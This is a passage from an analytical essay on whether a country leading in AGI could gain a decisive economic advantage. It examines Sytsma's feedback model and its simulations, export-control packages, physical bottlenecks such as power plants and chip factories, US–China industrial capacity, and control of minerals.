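Here Δκ is the gap in capital per person, and α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. If investment responds quickly, the capital gap grows until it equals the income gap, and the equation simplifies to Δy = Δx + Δz. If investment responds slowly, a new gap in technology or deployment has 70 percent of its full effect at first. The leader gains the rest as it builds up capital, at a pace that depends on the yearly depreciation rate, δ, which ranges from 7 to 12 percent.

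Deployment is z = ln(1 + ηa), where a is the number of AI agents per human worker and η is one agent's output relative to a person's. In the simulations, η ranges from 1 to 16. With two agents per worker, each as productive as a person, a bloc has three times the labour its people could supply alone.

### How a lead can widen without an intelligence explosion

After the head start fades, φ, ξ and ψ are zero and only the feedbacks are left. Suppose that hardware is plentiful and that both λx and λz are negative, so each gap would close if nothing sustained it. The equations are then:

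Change in Δx = λxΔx + βΔz

Change in Δz = ρΔx + λzΔz

A technology gap pushes the deployment gap up until the push, ρΔx, equals the decay, |λz|Δz. At that point Δz = ρΔx ÷ |λz|. A deployment gap of this size adds βρΔx ÷ |λz| to the technology gap every year, while copying removes |λx|Δx. The technology gap grows if the addition is larger than the removal, which means:

βρ > λxλz

The right-hand side is positive because it is the product of two negative numbers. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. The lead widens if the loop works faster than copying and saturation close the gaps.

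When hardware is scarce, the hardware gap takes the place of the deployment gap, both in what the leader learns and in what it earns. With fast investment, Δy becomes Δx + Δh, and the equations are:

Change in Δx = λxΔx + βΔh

Change in Δh = μΔx + (λh + μ)Δh

The same reasoning applies. The hardware gap settles where μΔx = |λh + μ|Δh, and the technology gap then grows if:

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

ρ has dropped out, because better technology can't widen the use of AI when there are no spare machines to run it on. The leader has to buy the machines first, so what matters is μ, the strength of the link from income to hardware. Sytsma calls this loop a hardware moat, because the shortage that slows the leader also keeps out a poorer follower. It can hold even if the technology spreads fairly freely.

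In an intelligence explosion, the gap widens even without either loop. If λx is positive, the right-hand side of the flywheel condition is negative, and the left-hand side is always zero or greater, so the condition holds however weak the other feedbacks are.

When hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the growth of the income gap but does not affect whether the technology and deployment gaps widen. When hardware is scarce, capital becomes part of the feedback loop and the exact condition for the gaps to widen is more complicated, but the leader still pulls ahead by investing its income in hardware.

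### The "stable gap" case

Sytsma works through several numerical cases. In the one he calls a stable gap, all three λ are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware, the gap widens because βρ (0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08) exceeds λxλz (−0.15 × −0.15 = 0.0225). With scarce hardware, it closes because βμ (0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01) is less than λx(λh + μ) (−0.15 × −0.10 = 0.015).

The same calculation gives clearer results for two of his other cases. In the "scaling wall", AI stops improving much and copying is fast. In the "development flywheel", copying is nearly as fast, but use and improvement strongly reinforce each other.

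| Case | βρ | λxλz | βμ | λx(λh + μ) | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 | 0.0625 | 0.0005 | 0.06 | Closes either way |
| Stable gap | 0.08 | 0.0225 | 0.01 | 0.015 | Depends on hardware |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.02 | Widens either way |

In the stable gap case, hardware can't stay plentiful. If the lead widened as the flywheel condition allows, the gaps would double about every five years, but the leader's hardware gap would settle at 30 percent of its deployment gap. Hardware would then limit deployment, and the lead would begin to close.

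With these numbers, the gap would have a half-life of about 32 years, so the lead would hardly change over 20 years. The name "stable gap" describes the gap's behavior during the simulated period, while the two conditions describe its long-run direction.

The distinction matters for every result in the study because being on one side of the threshold or the other may make little difference to a country for decades. In this case, raising μ from 0.05 to 0.065 makes the lead widen even with scarce hardware, but the gap then takes more than six centuries to double.

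With the other numbers unchanged and hardware plentiful, the lead closes only if copying alone would halve the technology gap in less than about 16 months. If hardware is scarce, halving the gap in seven years is enough, because the shortage prevents the leader from using its technology widely and gives followers much more time to copy it.

### What the simulations produced

Nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing each value uniformly and independently at random from its range. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment was either fast or slow. Each run covered 20 years.

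In RAND's model, a run counts as extreme if the leader's income reaches a hundred times the follower's. To get there from parity in 20 years, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. The illustrative leader that grew at 28 percent while its follower grew at 3 percent was only 77 times as large after 20 years, short of the threshold. With μ at 0.10, the top of its range, a leader with a hundredfold advantage spends ten times the follower's entire output on hardware each year.

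| Head start | Lead closes: fast investment | Lead closes: slow investment | Hundredfold gap: fast investment | Hundredfold gap: slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

Between 39 and 62 percent of the model's runs reach a hundredfold gap, depending on the head start and the speed of investment. A longer head start makes a gap that large more common, but the lead eventually closes in about 20 percent of runs whatever the head start, because closing depends on the feedbacks.

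The remaining runs, about 28 percent of the total, meet a condition for divergence but fall short of the hundredfold mark. After 20 years, the leader's income in these runs averages 1.3 times the follower's. Sytsma classes them as decisive economic advantages because the gap is on course to keep growing. This seems to conflict with his definition, which requires that the follower cannot restore the balance in time to matter. A country whose income is about 23 percent below its rival's may still be able to respond.

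Of the 2,024 runs that reach a hundredfold gap, 1,942, or 96 percent, include an intelligence explosion. The hardware moat accounts for 80 and the development flywheel for two. Flywheels are rare because deployment usually outruns hardware, as in the stable gap case, and the outcome then depends on reinvestment. Sytsma gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one. Some runs with an intelligence explosion take only three years.

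The choice of a hundredfold mark matters little to these results. A fiftyfold mark would change the share by about one percentage point, partly because the model measures the gap in logarithms. Each time this gap doubles, the income ratio is squared, so a leader goes from twice the follower's income to 4 times, then 16 and then 256. A run that reaches 50 within 20 years will usually pass 100 as well.

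### How much the assumptions decide

These shares measure how much of the sampled range leads to each outcome, not how likely each outcome is. The range for λx runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62 percent of the runs use a value above zero, which amounts to assuming an intelligence explosion from the start. All of those runs diverge.

In RAND's model, about 78 percent of the roughly 2,500 runs with an intelligence explosion reach a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without one, about 5 percent reach that gap, 38 percent diverge more slowly, and 56 percent converge. Someone who accepted the rest of the model and gave an intelligence explosion a 10 percent chance would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13 percent. If they gave it a 25 percent chance, the figure would be about 24 percent.

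In runs without an intelligence explosion, scarce hardware often prevents divergence. About 86 percent of the parameter values drawn for these runs would meet the condition for divergence if hardware never ran short. With scarce hardware, a little under half do, which is close to the share of runs that diverged in the simulations.

Sytsma bases the upper limit of 0.50 for λx on estimates by Eth and Davidson, who studied how much automating AI research might speed up progress in AI software. This progress currently doubles effective computing power every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. He supposes that automation makes it four times as fast, that half of software progress matters to the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up survives copying. This gives 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4, or about 0.53. If only a twentieth of the speed-up survived, the limit would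 fall to about 0.1.

His number also doesn't fit the equation he uses it in. It is the speed at which the leader's technology would outgrow the follower's, but in the equation λx multiplies the existing gap, so that speed depends on how large the gap already is. The two speeds match only when the gap is 1, meaning that the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good. At a gap of 3, meaning about 20 times as good, the equation makes the leader pull away three times as fast as the estimate implies.

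Later work offers some evidence on whether λx is above zero. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power. In Sytsma's model, λx can be positive, with the more advanced bloc pulling away, only if technology grows faster the more advanced it is. Even then, copying might outweigh the effect.

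Their condition is met when the product of three quantities exceeds one. The first is how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort. They set this at 1, since algorithmic progress and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. The second is how much AI capability rises when algorithms improve, which is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third is how much more productive each additional index point makes AI research. For the product to exceed one, this must be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that it has been about 9 percent since coding agents arrived, and is rising.

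If that is right, AI progress doesn't yet sustain its own acceleration, and λx is currently low in Sytsma's range, where the hundredfold outcome is rare. They call their estimate rough, and AGI would presumably help with research much more than current systems do. They also distinguish between AI getting better at optimising algorithms and getting better at economically valuable work in general. Progress could accelerate in AI research without accelerating in the rest of the economy, in which case Sytsma's assumption that half of it carries over would be too high.

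The assumed head starts can be very large too. An average draw for φ or ξ is 0.5 a year, so a 24-month head start widens each of the two gaps to 1 before any feedback or decay. With fast investment, the income gap is then 2, so the leader is already more than seven times as rich as the follower. The highest draws would make it about 55 times as rich. Some of the 62 percent in that row of the table therefore comes from assuming a very large initial lead. This affects the three-month figures less, because an average draw gives a lead of under 30 percent.

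But copying might be faster than Sytsma allows. His lower limit for λx gives the technology gap a half-life of 2.3 years. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that is six months behind and closes about a tenth of the capability gap each month by learning from the leader. That gap has a half-life of about six and a half months, which in the stable gap case would be short enough to close the lead even with plentiful hardware.

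Gan, however, chose his rate so that the follower would catch a halted leader in 12 months, a target he took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, rather than estimating it. His rate also describes only what the follower learns from the leader, whereas λx combines copying with any tendency of the leader's technology to speed up its own progress. The comparison is still a reason to doubt that Sytsma's range covers all the plausible cases of convergence, even though it extends to a strong intelligence explosion in the direction of divergence.

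The equations also rule out any reversal. Every effect of one gap on another is positive or zero, so a gap that begins in the leader's favour can shrink to nothing but can't change sign. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), which simulates the American and Chinese economies, allows a reversal. In that simulation, the United States keeps its lead while AI assists people, but when AI works independently, the number of AI agents and their capability matter more. China may then narrow the gap in output and, under certain conditions, overtake the United States. This single simulation is no better evidence about the future than Sytsma's, but countries have overtaken economic leaders often enough in the past that a model of leadership should probably allow for it.

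### Intervening at a fivefold gap

For the runs that reach a hundredfold gap, Sytsma also tests whether a follower could have prevented it. He lets each run continue until the leader is five times as rich as the follower, then applies a package of measures until year 20.

"Full-stack denial" combines controls on advanced computing with limits on the leader's supply chains and construction of new hardware. Its medium form cuts β and μ by a fifth, increases the effect of hardware shortages by 40 percent, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards, purchasing rules and restrictions on suppliers. Its medium form cuts ρ by a fifth and β by a tenth, and lowers λz by 0.02. For both policies, the changes are half as large in the weak form and one and a half times as large in the strong form.

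| Package | Strength | Hundredfold gap avoided, with an intelligence explosion | Hundredfold gap avoided, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works well against a lead that depends on hardware and experience, because it weakens several links in the loop at once, but it does little against an intelligence explosion. When the hundredfold gap emerges anyway, strong denial still delays it by about seven years without an intelligence explosion, but by only 1.3 years with one.

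The contrast is not very surprising, because the strong form lowers λx by only 0.06, and an intelligence explosion with λx at 0.30 is still one at 0.24. A policy that slowed the leader's AI research more than this would do better, but Sytsma doesn't claim to know how much real controls could achieve. The 92.8 percent figure comes from only about 80 runs.

He concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results show that acting early helps, but they don't clearly show that it matters more than force. If there is an intelligence explosion, strong denial works in about a quarter of cases when it begins early and in 11.5 percent when it begins at a fivefold gap, so acting early roughly doubles the success rate. But moving from weak to strong denial at the fivefold gap nearly quadruples it. Without an intelligence explosion, strong denial works about equally well across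 a range of early starting points.

It is also unclear whether the follower could carry out such a policy. By this point it has a fifth of the leader's income, yet it has to restrict the leader's access to chips, materials or markets. The simulations leave out the cost of doing this and any retaliation. A follower that controlled something the leader could not replace might manage it, but one that relied on the leader for its own AI would have a lot to lose.

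### What the model leaves out

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so that no job still requires people. This makes additional AI more valuable than it would be if people were still essential. He considers imperfect substitution in an appendix. In that case, when AI and human labour contribute equally to effective labour, a 1% increase in AI deployment raises effective labour by only about 0.5%. The increase approaches 1% as AI takes over most of the work. Imperfect substitution doesn't rule out a decisive economic advantage, but it weakens the feedbacks while human labour still matters, which might well be when followers have the best chance to catch up.

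The model also holds all its parameters constant for 20 years. In reality, copying might become more worthwhile as the gap grows, because there is more to copy. Sytsma notes that if this effect were strong enough, the gap would level off at a very large size instead of growing forever. AI progress could also come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues show how it might accelerate while AI improves one part of the training process, then slow down when another part becomes the bottleneck. A λx of 0.3 would have very different consequences if it lasted three years rather than twenty.

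The income gap is per person, so it is a weaker guide to national power when populations differ. If the follower had four times as many people as the leader, a hundredfold gap in income per person would be a twenty-fivefold gap in total output, which is still overwhelming, but a fivefold gap would shrink to a modest lead. The model also does not cover whether the leader could turn its wealth into military power.

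The model has only two actors and no politics, which is its biggest omission for the question of whether institutions would matter. Third countries can't join the follower, sell to both sides or withhold something from the leader. The blocs don't trade goods with each other, and no government changes its policy except in the fivefold experiment. A finding that the lead widens therefore describes what happens when nobody organises a response.

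An agreement to license the leader's technology to others would make λx more negative, and an agreement to pool data centres among followers would shrink the hardware gap. In the stable gap case with scarce hardware, an agreement would only need to keep the half-life of the technology gap below seven years. With a strong intelligence explosion, it would have to slow the leader's research or share the results almost as fast as they appeared. Sytsma doesn't test any such agreement, because both of his packages work by denying the leader something.

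Finally, the model treats hardware as a single quantity that a country can buy with its income. Sytsma acknowledges that chip factories, data centres and energy supplies are different constraints, and that a chip shortage might limit training of new AI models while an electricity shortage might limit their use. A country that could pay for all three might still wait years for the one that took longest to build.

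## How fast power plants, chip factories and robots would let the leader grow

Chipmaking already shows how slow physical work limits the gains from faster computation. Before a factory can print a circuit, computers have to calculate the masks, the patterned plates through which light falls on the silicon. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites reports from Nvidia, TSMC and the software company Synopsys that they made some of these calculations 40 to 60 times faster. But according to a 2021 industry account, silicon wafers spend about 12 weeks in the factory on average, and wafers for advanced chips spend 14 to 20 weeks there. If the masks took two weeks to calculate and the wafers took 16 weeks to process, making the calculations 50 times faster would shorten the job from 18 weeks to just over 16.

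A leader with AGI might have as many engineers and planners as its computers could run, but still have to wait for physical construction across its whole economy.

### Why unlimited thinking might only double output

Suppose that output, Y, depends on cognitive work, C, and physical capacity, P, which covers factories, power plants, vehicles and robots:

Y = 1 / (0.5/C + 0.5/P)

C and P both start at 1, and so does output. Economists call such inputs complements, because more of one is worth little without more of the other. If P stays at 1 while C grows, the results are:

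| Cognitive work (C) | Output (Y) | Share of income going to owners of physical capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 67% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 91% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 99% |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 100% |

Output can't rise above 2, because 0.5/C shrinks toward zero as C grows while 0.5/P stays the same. The income shares assume that, under competition, each input earns what it adds to output. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) use a more general version of this function and also expect the share going to physical capital, including computers and robots, to approach 100 percent. So if a country sold cheap thinking to the world, most of the income might go to whoever owned the machines.

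The ceiling of 2 depends on how easily one input can replace the other. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. This function uses an elasticity of 0.5. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a similar estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour, though labour includes physical as well as mental work. The ceiling would be 1.6 at an elasticity of 0.4 and 16 at 0.8, so a modest error in the elasticity can change it greatly.

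The ceiling disappears if physical capacity can build more of itself. With unlimited C, the function becomes Y = 2P, so doubling physical capacity (P) doubles output (Y). If robots could staff the new factories and build the next ones, the economy could grow as fast as its machines could copy themselves.

### Whether people would still hold things up

Jones and Tonetti doubt that automation will reach the last human tasks quickly. In their model every task is essential, so even infinite output from some tasks would leave total output finite. Automation speeds up growth in their simulations because machines improve faster than people and help find ideas for automating more tasks. But if AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until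 about 2060. They call these numbers preliminary.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI developers to such bottlenecks. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) considers a mild version of the problem, in which people still have to do one task in 20. Workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, and output could grow twentyfold before the country ran short of people. The arithmetic is right if the freed workers can do the remaining task, but a translator, for example, may not make a good electrician.

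Binder also starts at a later stage of automation than the economists do. Jones and Tonetti simulate decades in which automation spreads from task to task. Binder begins on the day when AI can do all the cognitive work that people do, and argues that robots would follow soon after. The two accounts could both be right, in which case growth would be slow until machines could do the last important tasks, and then very fast.

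How soon robots would follow is much less certain. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) works through an example in which machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. The long gap comes from assuming that physical work needs ten million times as much computing as cognitive work, and that computing grows by about 22 percent a year. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power devoted to frontier AI models is doubling every six months. At that rate the gap would be less than 12 years, although such growth is unlikely to last indefinitely.

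Binder's evidence for a short gap is that remote-controlled machines have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s and have since built structures under water and performed surgery. In those cases a person supplied the judgement, and the hardware was good enough. This is persuasive evidence that robots could do skilled work at a fixed station. It is weaker evidence that they could cheaply do the odd jobs on a building site, where the ground is muddy and the work changes from day to day.

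### How long physical capital would take to double

Davidson, writing for Forethought, expects the world's roughly $400 trillion of physical capital to double in about a year just after AGI. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, the figure Sytsma uses. Even if people invested all of that in new capital, the stock would take nearly three years to double. Doubling it in one year would require each dollar of capital to produce almost three times as much as it does now.

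Binder gets a similar doubling time from the US government's 2017 tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He replaces the workers with robots, keeps the production methods of 2017, and calculates the fastest rate at which the economy could grow by reinvesting its output. The economy doubles about once a year, or in well under two years if he includes construction delays. Making the robots and computer chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the result, because they are a small part of what the economy produces. If the economy reinvested only half of its output, it would double every 20 months.

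The economy in this calculation grows faster than today's partly because it produces machinery, materials, energy and factories, and very few consumer goods. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of their investment replaces worn-out equipment.

The one-year figure therefore applies to an economy that already has the right machines. When Binder starts from today's economy, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. These figures are better for judging a new lead because they include the years when robots are scarce and investors bid against each other for machine tools.

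Binder also estimates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks by doing work that would otherwise cost $30 an hour. That assumes it works around the clock. At 40 hours a week it would take 25 weeks, not counting electricity, computing and repairs. Even a six-month payback would attract a lot of investment.

Some estimates are much faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the effective number of robots could double in months even if robots financed all their own growth. It also points to duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in less than 48 hours. Duckweed is good evidence that physics allows fast copying, but it doesn't show how soon engineers could build machines that copy themselves as quickly. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss doubling times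 as short as a week. They divide the "industrial explosion" into three phases: AI directing human workers, machines that copy themselves, and manufacturing with atomic precision.

There are still very few humanoid robots. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) calculates that their number would have to grow by 73.5 percent a year to equal the human population by 2050. That means doubling every 15 months for 25 years, which implies a starting stock of roughly ten thousand. Robots could matter economically well before then if each produced more than a person does, and most useful robots needn't look human.

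### What construction delays do to growth

A chip plant takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5 years, according to the engineering sources that Sytsma uses to set the hardware terms in his model. Delays like these slow growth because the plants opening today are the ones that a smaller economy could afford to start years ago. If *r* is the growth rate with no delay and *T* is the building time in years, the actual growth rate *g* satisfies:

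g = r e^(−gT)

With *r* set at 0.69, which gives a doubling every year when there is no delay, the formula gives:

| Time to build all new capital | Doubling time of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 years |
| 1.25 years (fastest data centre) | 1.7 years |
| 2.5 years (fastest chip plant) | 2.2 years |
| 5.5 years (slowest data centre) | 3.2 years |
| 6.5 years (slowest chip plant) | 3.6 years |

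Long delays slow growth a lot but don't stop it. A country can start ten chip plants at once if it has the equipment and the money, so its output may stay flat for several years and then jump. For a country with a short lead, the bigger problem is that even the fastest data centre in this range takes 15 months to build. If the leader is six to nine months ahead, as Dan Wang estimates American laboratories are, it can't start and finish one before its rival has the same AI. During its lead, it would have to rely on facilities that already existed or were nearly complete.

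AGI might shorten these times, but much of the delay has little to do with a lack of intelligence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted 635 chip plants built between 1990 and 2020, according to TrendForce. The average time from breaking ground to production was 584 days in Japan, 620 in South Korea, 654 in Taiwan, 701 in China and 736 in the United States. A plant builder quoted by Semiconductor Digest gives 38 months for the United States, counting from permits and design, and mentions one very large plant in Taiwan that took about 20 months. He also puts American construction costs at about twice Taiwan's. Better AI might well speed up design and paperwork, but plants would still need government approval.

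Supplying a data centre with electricity often takes longer than constructing the building. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) reports that a typical data centre takes 18 to 36 months to build, while the power grid takes five to ten years. New projects in Amsterdam and Tokyo take about ten years from planning to operation. A company can generate its own power instead of waiting for the grid. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) estimates that an off-grid site could start in about 24 months if its developer orders the equipment carefully.

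The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes physical limits as less restrictive, at least until 2030. It expects planned energy projects to support training runs of around 10 gigawatts, and notes that a large AI company can keep expanding for a while by taking a bigger share of the world's chips. But taking chips from competitors does not add to the world's supply, and a country would need a much larger supply to run AI workers and robots throughout its economy than a company needs to train a larger model.

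### American computers and Chinese power plants

China used 10.4 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 5 percent more than in 2024, according to Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026). That was more than the European Union, Russia, India and Japan combined. Large American power plants generated 4.43 trillion, according to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. China's increase, about half a trillion kilowatt-hours, was more than twice what all US data centres together used. *AI for AI* (2026) puts their consumption at just over 0.2 trillion in 2025, or 4.8 percent of American demand, up from 1.9 percent in 2018.

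The difference in construction is even larger. pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026) reports that China's total generating capacity rose 16.1 percent in 2025 to 3,890 gigawatts, which means a net addition of about 540 gigawatts. The United States added 53 gigawatts that year, by the EIA's count, and developers plan to add 86 in 2026. More than a quarter of that planned capacity is batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it. Developers also cancelled nearly 76 gigawatts of American projects in 2025, about twice as much as in 2024, according to the American Public Power Association's *Americas Electricity Generation Capacity 2026 Update* (2026).

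| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 2025 | 10.4 trillion kWh used | 4.43 trillion kWh generated by large plants |
| Generating capacity added, 2025 | About 540 GW | 53 GW |
| Average time to build a chip plant, 1990–2020 | 701 days | 736 days |
| Computing capacity, by Wang's rough estimate | 1 | 7 |

Generating capacity overstates China's advantage, because most of the capacity China adds is wind and solar, which produce less electricity per gigawatt than plants that can run day and night. Wind and solar made up 47 percent of Chinese capacity at the end of 2025 but generated 22 percent of the country's electricity that year, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026).

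Chinese construction has also slowed. Developers installed about 124 gigawatts of solar in the first ten months of 2026, according to pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026), compared with 315 in all of 2025. Total capacity reached 4,160 gigawatts in October, but the average plant ran for 214 fewer hours over those ten months than a year earlier, according to WAM's *China’s installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (2026). Generation by China's larger producers grew by 1.8 percent over the same months, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). The EIA (2026) forecast in January that American generation would grow by 1.1 percent in 2026. The falling running hours suggest that China has more plants than it currently needs. This spare capacity wastes money in an ordinary year, but it would be useful if China suddenly wanted to power millions of robots.

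China is also the world's largest manufacturer and installs more industrial robots each year than any other country. Its weakness is advanced chips, of which McKinsey describes Taiwan as by far the top producer. The United States also depends on Taiwan and ASML, but it faces fewer restrictions on buying from them.

### Whether a lead in AI makes up for less industry

These differences can go into the production function. Give the United States seven units of cognitive work and one of physical capacity, and China one unit of cognitive work and two of physical capacity. Computing is a poor measure of cognitive work and electricity a poor measure of industry, so only the pattern matters:

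| | American output | Chinese output |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.75 | 1.33 |
| Both have ten times as much cognitive work | 1.97 | 3.33 |
| Only the United States has ten times as much | 1.97 | 1.33 |

The American lead in AI matters most while cognitive work is scarce. Once the United States and China both have plenty, China produces more, even though the United States still has seven times as much AI. MacAskill and Davidson discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one, and suggest that such states might have a structural advantage in building. CFR reports that some American state governments have pushed back against new data centres, which fits that suggestion.

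The bottom row shows why access to AI matters so much in this comparison. If China couldn't get better AI, its factories would be of limited help. But with half of China's physical capacity, the United States would need to keep its lead long enough to double its own just to draw level. An economy that doubled every year would fall slightly short, growing by a factor of 1.7 in the nine months at the top of Wang's range. Binder points out that a two-year head start at that speed would quadruple production, which would give the United States twice China's capacity. If capacity took four years to double, as Binder expects of electricity at first, it would grow by a factor of only 1.4 in two years. The leader needs a head start longer than its own doubling time, which is probably several years in the period just after AGI.

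### Buying or directing industry elsewhere

The leader might not need factories at home if its companies could buy the ones abroad. Davidson raises this possibility but doesn't settle it.

The leader could hardly buy all the world's existing physical capital at the start. If that capital is spread around the world in the same way as output, about $300 trillion of it is outside the United States. Buying half of that would cost $150 trillion, or six years of American output, and owners who expected an industrial boom would ask for more than today's price. But if the world's capital doubled every year, today's capital would be only an eighth of the total after three years. By then, paying for new capital would have left a country owning far more than buying existing capital would have.

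The money for new power plants, chip factories and robots would come from whoever earned the most in the early years, which depends on how much AI suppliers compete. Suppose that foreign firms use AI to increase their cognitive work tenfold, and their output rises by 82 percent. If AI companies compete, cognitive work would earn only 9 percent of the new output, and the factory owners could pay for the next factories themselves. A single supplier that charged for the whole gain would collect 45 percent, enough to buy a large part of the new capital. A leader that wanted to own the world's industry would therefore do better with one AI company than with five, even if its own consumers objected to the prices.

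Foreign ownership takes income out of the country where the machines stand. Growiec and colleagues account for this in their equation for national income by subtracting the share of capital and AI that foreigners own. Suppose a country produces 100, of which 80 goes to owners of physical capital, 15 to AI companies and 5 to human workers. If foreigners own half of the capital and all of the AI, residents keep 45, although GDP is still 100. A 20 percent tax on capital and AI income would bring in another 11 from the foreign owners.

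Even so, governments want factories on their own territory, including foreign-owned ones. TSMC has set up plants in the United States, Japan and Germany, which Patel, Lee and Koch (2025) attribute to those governments' efforts to attract the company. American companies have also gone abroad. OpenAI and Microsoft are working with the Emirati company G42 on a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi, according to CFR.

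A plant's location matters most when governments quarrel. The host government can tax or seize a factory, or cut off its electricity, and the owner can't move it. The leader can respond by no longer supplying the AI that runs it. In the example above, the host's output would then fall from 1.82 back to 1, a loss of 45 percent. That would be a powerful threat if the leader had the only good AI. If the host could switch to a Chinese system that did half as much cognitive work, it would keep the factory and its output would fall only to 1.67.

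## Who controls minerals, land, the seabed and space

A country that loses access to foreign factories can build its own in a few years, but it can't create a copper deposit or a desert. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) likewise counts chips, robots and power plants as capital, because an economy can make more of them, and treats land, minerals and sunlight as fixed. Once machines can do all the work, labour stops being scarce and these fixed resources may limit growth instead. How much their owners gain depends on how easily others can do without the resources.

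### What the owner of a fixed resource earns

Suppose a resource earns 5 percent of all income today and its supply never changes, while every other input, including machines and AI, grows a hundredfold. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between the resource and everything else:

| Elasticity of substitution | Resource's share after other inputs grow 10 times | Resource's share after they grow 100 times | Growth in total output after 100 times | Growth in the owner's income after 100 times |
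|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to replace) | 34% | 84% | 17 times | 280 times |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 79 times | 79 times |
| 2 (easy to replace) | 1.6% | 0.5% | 91 times | 10 times |

The owner's income rises in every row. But at an elasticity of 2, it grows much more slowly than the economy, so if a country lived off such a resource, its economy would shrink relative to the leader's. At 0.5, total output cannot exceed 20 times its starting level, and nearly all of the gain goes to the owner.

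Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, think a hard limit of that kind is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future. Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, and their share is not rising noticeably. They concentrate on an elasticity of 1, at which output eventually grows at the rate of technological progress divided by the resource's share. A fixed resource then stops growth from accelerating without limit, but with a 5 percent share, technology that improves by 1 percent a year still gives growth of about 20 percent a year.

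Land may be easier to replace. *Land and Infinite Debt Rollover* (2025) cites estimates above 1 for the elasticity of substitution between land and other inputs in real estate, where a builder short of land can add floors. It also notes that agriculture's share of GDP falls as countries develop.

This evidence comes from economies that grew slowly and had decades to adjust. Firms can replace very little within a year, so the short-run elasticity is lower. An economy that doubled every year might keep running into shortages that a slower one would avoid.

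### Who mines and who refines

A resource can earn little and still give its owner a lot of leverage. Rare earths are 17 metals used mainly in strong magnets, including those in electric motors. According to the International Energy Agency, they account for less than 1 percent of a car's value, and tripling their price would make the car only 0.1 percent more expensive. Yet when supplies ran short in 2025, some carmakers had to stop production.

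The US Geological Survey's *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026), *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026) and *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026) give output by country. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (The National, 2026) adds the refining share for rare earths used in magnets, and the IEA covers uranium.

| Resource | Mining, 2025 | Refining | Known supply at 2025 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths | China 69%, United States 13%, Australia 7% | China 91% (magnet rare earths, 2024) | Over 200 years of reserves |
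| Gallium | By-product, mainly of aluminium ore | China 99% (first stage) | Over 1,000 years in known aluminium ore |
| Copper | Chile 23%, Congo 14%, Peru 12%, China 8% | China 48% | 43 years of reserves |
| Uranium | Top three countries, almost 75% | Top three countries, about 70% (conversion and enrichment) | n/a |

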